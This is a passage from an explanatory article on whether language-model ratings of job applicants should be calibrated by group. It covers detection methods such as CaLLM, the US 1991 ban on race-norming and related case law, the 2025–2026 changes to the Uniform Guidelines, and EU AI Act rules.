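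Kobalczyk and van der Schaar search for groups without a predefined list. Their method learns to place cases with similar errors close together, then averages the errors among neighbors. In an artificial test with 10,000 cases, a score of 75 meant a success rate of about 52%, 75% or 89%, depending on which of three hidden clusters a case belonged to. The overall calibration curve looked nearly perfect despite these differences, but the method's error estimates had a correlation of 0.95 with the true errors. Across twelve language models and four real test sets, they often found such hidden differences, though some models were wrong by about the same amount everywhere.

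A search like this can easily find patterns that are due to chance. A method that is allowed to treat each person as a separate group can fit every outcome perfectly, so Kobalczyk and van der Schaar penalize neighborhoods that contain too few cases.

### Outcome data, small groups and drift

Every method described here needs outcomes, and it copies any bias in them, such as managers' underrating of good work in group B.

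Scores for small groups are hard to correct even when the outcomes are fair. If only 20 people in a group have a given score, replacing it with their observed success rate can easily introduce an error of 8 points into a score that was correct. CaLLM's guarantee is also weaker for rare groups. Other things being equal, its limit on the remaining error is five times as high for a group that makes up 1% of cases as for one that makes up 25%.

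A correction can also go out of date. The employer in the running example has to wait a year for reviews, so any correction is based on applicants from at least a year ago. The software company may have replaced the model since then. An employer who kept the old CVs can solve that problem by scoring them with the new model and fitting a new correction to the known outcomes. Rescoring old CVs does not help if the applicants have changed, for example because more of them now use AI to polish their CVs.

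### Race-norming and the 1991 ban

The US Congress has banned one way of adjusting scores by group. Public employment offices used the General Aptitude Test Battery to refer job seekers to employers. In the 1980s, many of these offices reported each applicant's score as a percentile within one of three groups: Black applicants, Hispanic applicants, and everyone else. Under this practice, which became known as race-norming, a Black applicant could get a higher percentile than a white applicant with the same number of correct answers.

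The Civil Rights Act of 1991 ended the practice of adjusting employment test scores by group. Under 42 U.S.C. 2000e-2(l), employers may not use race, color, religion, sex or national origin to adjust scores, set different cut-off scores or otherwise alter the results of tests used to select or refer people for jobs or promotions.

Race-norming and group calibration both treat the same raw score differently by group, but they answer different questions. A percentile within a group shows how a person compares with the group's other members. A calibrated score shows how likely the person is to succeed. Suppose an applicant from A and an applicant from B both have a raw score of 75, which is higher than 55% of scores in A and 80% of scores in B:

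| | Applicant from A | Applicant from B |
|---|---|---|
| Percentile within the group | 55 | 80 |
| Calibrated score if 60% succeed in both groups | 60 | 60 |
| Calibrated score if 60% succeed in A and 50% in B | 60 | 50 |
| Calibrated score if 60% succeed in A and 70% in B | 60 | 70 |

The percentiles are the same in all three cases because they do not depend on outcomes. In the second case, race-norming raises the B applicant above the A applicant, while calibration puts the A applicant higher.

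The test battery probably resembled the second case. A National Academy of Sciences panel concluded in 1989 that predictions from a single formula were, if anything, slightly too high for Black workers. If so, calibrating by group would have lowered their scores. The panel still supported adjusting scores in favor of minority applicants because, among people who could do the job well, the unadjusted test would screen out a larger share of Black applicants than white applicants. Like ProPublica's argument about COMPAS, this argument concerns error rates rather than what a score predicts.

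### Does the ban cover group calibration?

On a plain reading, the ban makes a separate curve for each race or sex illegal in hiring, because the curve changes a person's score based on their group. The ban has no exception for changes that make predictions more accurate. The Supreme Court read it in much the same way in *Ricci v. DeStefano* (2009), reasoning that an employer who may not rescore a test by race also may not throw out the results because of race.

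A defender of group calibration could reply that Congress wanted to stop employers from giving people with the same ability different results. If a 75 means an 85% chance of success in one group and 65% in another, leaving the scores alone also treats equally promising people differently. *Bauer v. Lynch* (2016), a case about FBI fitness tests, gives this view some support. The FBI required at least 30 push-ups from male trainees and 14 from female trainees, and a federal appeals court ruled that different minimums are lawful if they require the same level of fitness from men and women. But the ruling rests on physical differences between the sexes, so it would be hard to extend to race or to ratings of CVs.

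An older Supreme Court case is a bigger obstacle. In *Los Angeles Department of Water and Power v. Manhart* (1978), an employer made women pay about 15% more into its pension plan because women live longer on average. The prediction was correct, but the Court ruled against the employer because the law protects individuals, and many women do not live longer than the average man. Group calibration has the same problem, because it would lower a B applicant's score on the grounds that other members of B did less well.

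Two other ways around the ban also look weak. An employer could argue that a language model's rating of a CV is not a "test", or could give the model each applicant's race from the start, so that there is no earlier score to adjust. Even if either one worked, Title VII, the part of US civil rights law that covers employment, separately prohibits treating applicants differently because of race or sex.

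Employers have more freedom when they use group data to design a score and then apply the same formula to everyone. In *Hayden v. County of Nassau* (1999), an appeals court allowed a county to choose the parts of a police exam with racial differences in mind, because the county scored all candidates the same way. Under *Ricci*, employers may also consider how to make a test fair to all races before they give it. An employer could therefore compare success rates by group, find that the score leaves out something relevant, and add that information for everyone. The employer could also choose a better outcome for the score to predict, as the developer of the hospital score did.

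This may not be enough to close the gap. In the multicalibration example, the 1991 ban does not cover the correction for career changers, because a career change is not one of the listed traits, but it does appear to prohibit the correction for A members. With only the correction for career changers, success rates in A and B still differ by 10 points at each score.

A method like CaLLM falls somewhere in between if it isn't given applicants' groups. It applies one formula to everyone, but the text may reveal an applicant's race, as hobbies and languages did in the Singapore résumés, and the method could learn to lower scores for those details. Whether this counts as an adjustment "on the basis of" race would probably depend on what the employer knew and intended.

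### The Uniform Guidelines in 2026

US law also limits practices that harm a group without treating its members differently on purpose. Under this rule, called disparate impact, an employer whose selection method screens out one group much more often may have to show that the method is related to the job. The Uniform Guidelines on Employee Selection Procedures describe how to show this. According to NT Lakis' *OPM Removes Uniform Guidelines References From Federal Hiring Regulations*, the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC), the Labor and Justice Departments and the Civil Service Commission adopted the guidelines in 1978. The guidelines are the source of the 0.8 warning level for selection-rate ratios, known as the "four-fifths rule". Under them, employers should also check, where feasible, whether a group gets lower scores without doing correspondingly worse at the job, which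 is close to checking group calibration.

In April 2025, President Trump ordered federal agencies to give disparate-impact cases low priority. *DOJ concludes employment disparate impact rules unconstitutional* (Knappenberger, 2026) reports that the Justice Department's Office of Legal Counsel went further on June 9, 2026, calling the EEOC's guidelines unconstitutional because they push employers toward race-based decisions. In the office's view, disparate-impact law should cover only practices that suggest a significant likelihood of intentional discrimination, and courts should presume that selection methods are related to the job. Under this standard, an employer would have little legal reason to check what its scores predict.

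Former federal equal-employment officials disagree with the opinion, according to Husch Blackwell's *EEOC Rescinds 40-Year-Old Guidance*. They argue that the Supreme Court has found no conflict between the rules on disparate impact and those on intentional discrimination, and that the opinion relies heavily on a view that only Justice Scalia expressed in *Ricci*.

The federal government has since begun to withdraw the Guidelines. On July 31, the Office of Personnel Management, which oversees federal hiring, removed them from its regulations but kept the requirement that federal hiring methods be related to the job. In July, National Law Review's *The EEOC's Regulatory Agenda* (2026) reported that the EEOC also planned to rescind them. Law360's *EEOC Poised To Withdraw Disparate Impact Guidance* later reported that the proposal had gone to the White House for review.

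TrustList's *EEOC votes to rescind the Uniform Guidelines and the four-fifths rule* reports that the commission approved the rescission by 2 votes to 1 on December 8, 2026. This needs confirmation from a stronger source. NPR's *Trump's EEOC overturns 1966 rule requiring companies to report workers' race* (2026) does not mention the Guidelines. It covers a different 2–1 vote that day, which ended the requirement that large companies send the commission an annual breakdown of their workforce by race, ethnicity and sex. Companies may still keep such data, but some will probably stop collecting it, and without it they cannot check what a score means for each group.

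Withdrawing the Guidelines leaves disparate-impact law in force, because Congress wrote it into Title VII in 1991. The EEOC notes that under Title VII it can issue binding regulations only on procedures, recordkeeping and reporting. Workers can still sue, as the plaintiffs in the Workday case have done. Burrows (2026), a former EEOC chair, argues in *A Labor Day Prescription for Preserving Fair Employment in the Digital Age* that the law is still right to judge any AI hiring tool by whether it measures what the job requires.

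Disparate-impact law is nevertheless a poor safeguard against scores that mean different things for different groups, because a case normally starts with unequal selection rates. Model X in the hiring example selected both groups equally often, so there may be no disparity to challenge. The 1991 ban on adjusting scores also remains in force, and the Justice Department's argument for colorblind decisions does not make correcting scores by race any safer for employers.

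### European rules

The EU's AI Act classifies most AI systems for recruiting and evaluating job applicants as high-risk. Their developers must examine training and test data for biases that could lead to illegal discrimination. They may process sensitive data, such as ethnic origin, to detect and correct bias, but only when strictly necessary and with safeguards. These duties were due to apply from August 2026, but in November 2025 the European Commission proposed delaying them until as late as December 2027.

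Permission to use sensitive data in this way does not let employers score applicants differently by race or sex. EU equality law generally prohibits less favorable treatment on these grounds, and accurate statistics are not always a defense. In *Test-Achats* (2011), the EU's Court of Justice struck down an exception that let insurers charge men and women different prices based on real differences in risk. The case concerned insurance rather than hiring, but its result resembles that of *Manhart*. In Europe too, an employer would face less legal risk by using group data to find a score's errors and then improving the score for everyone.
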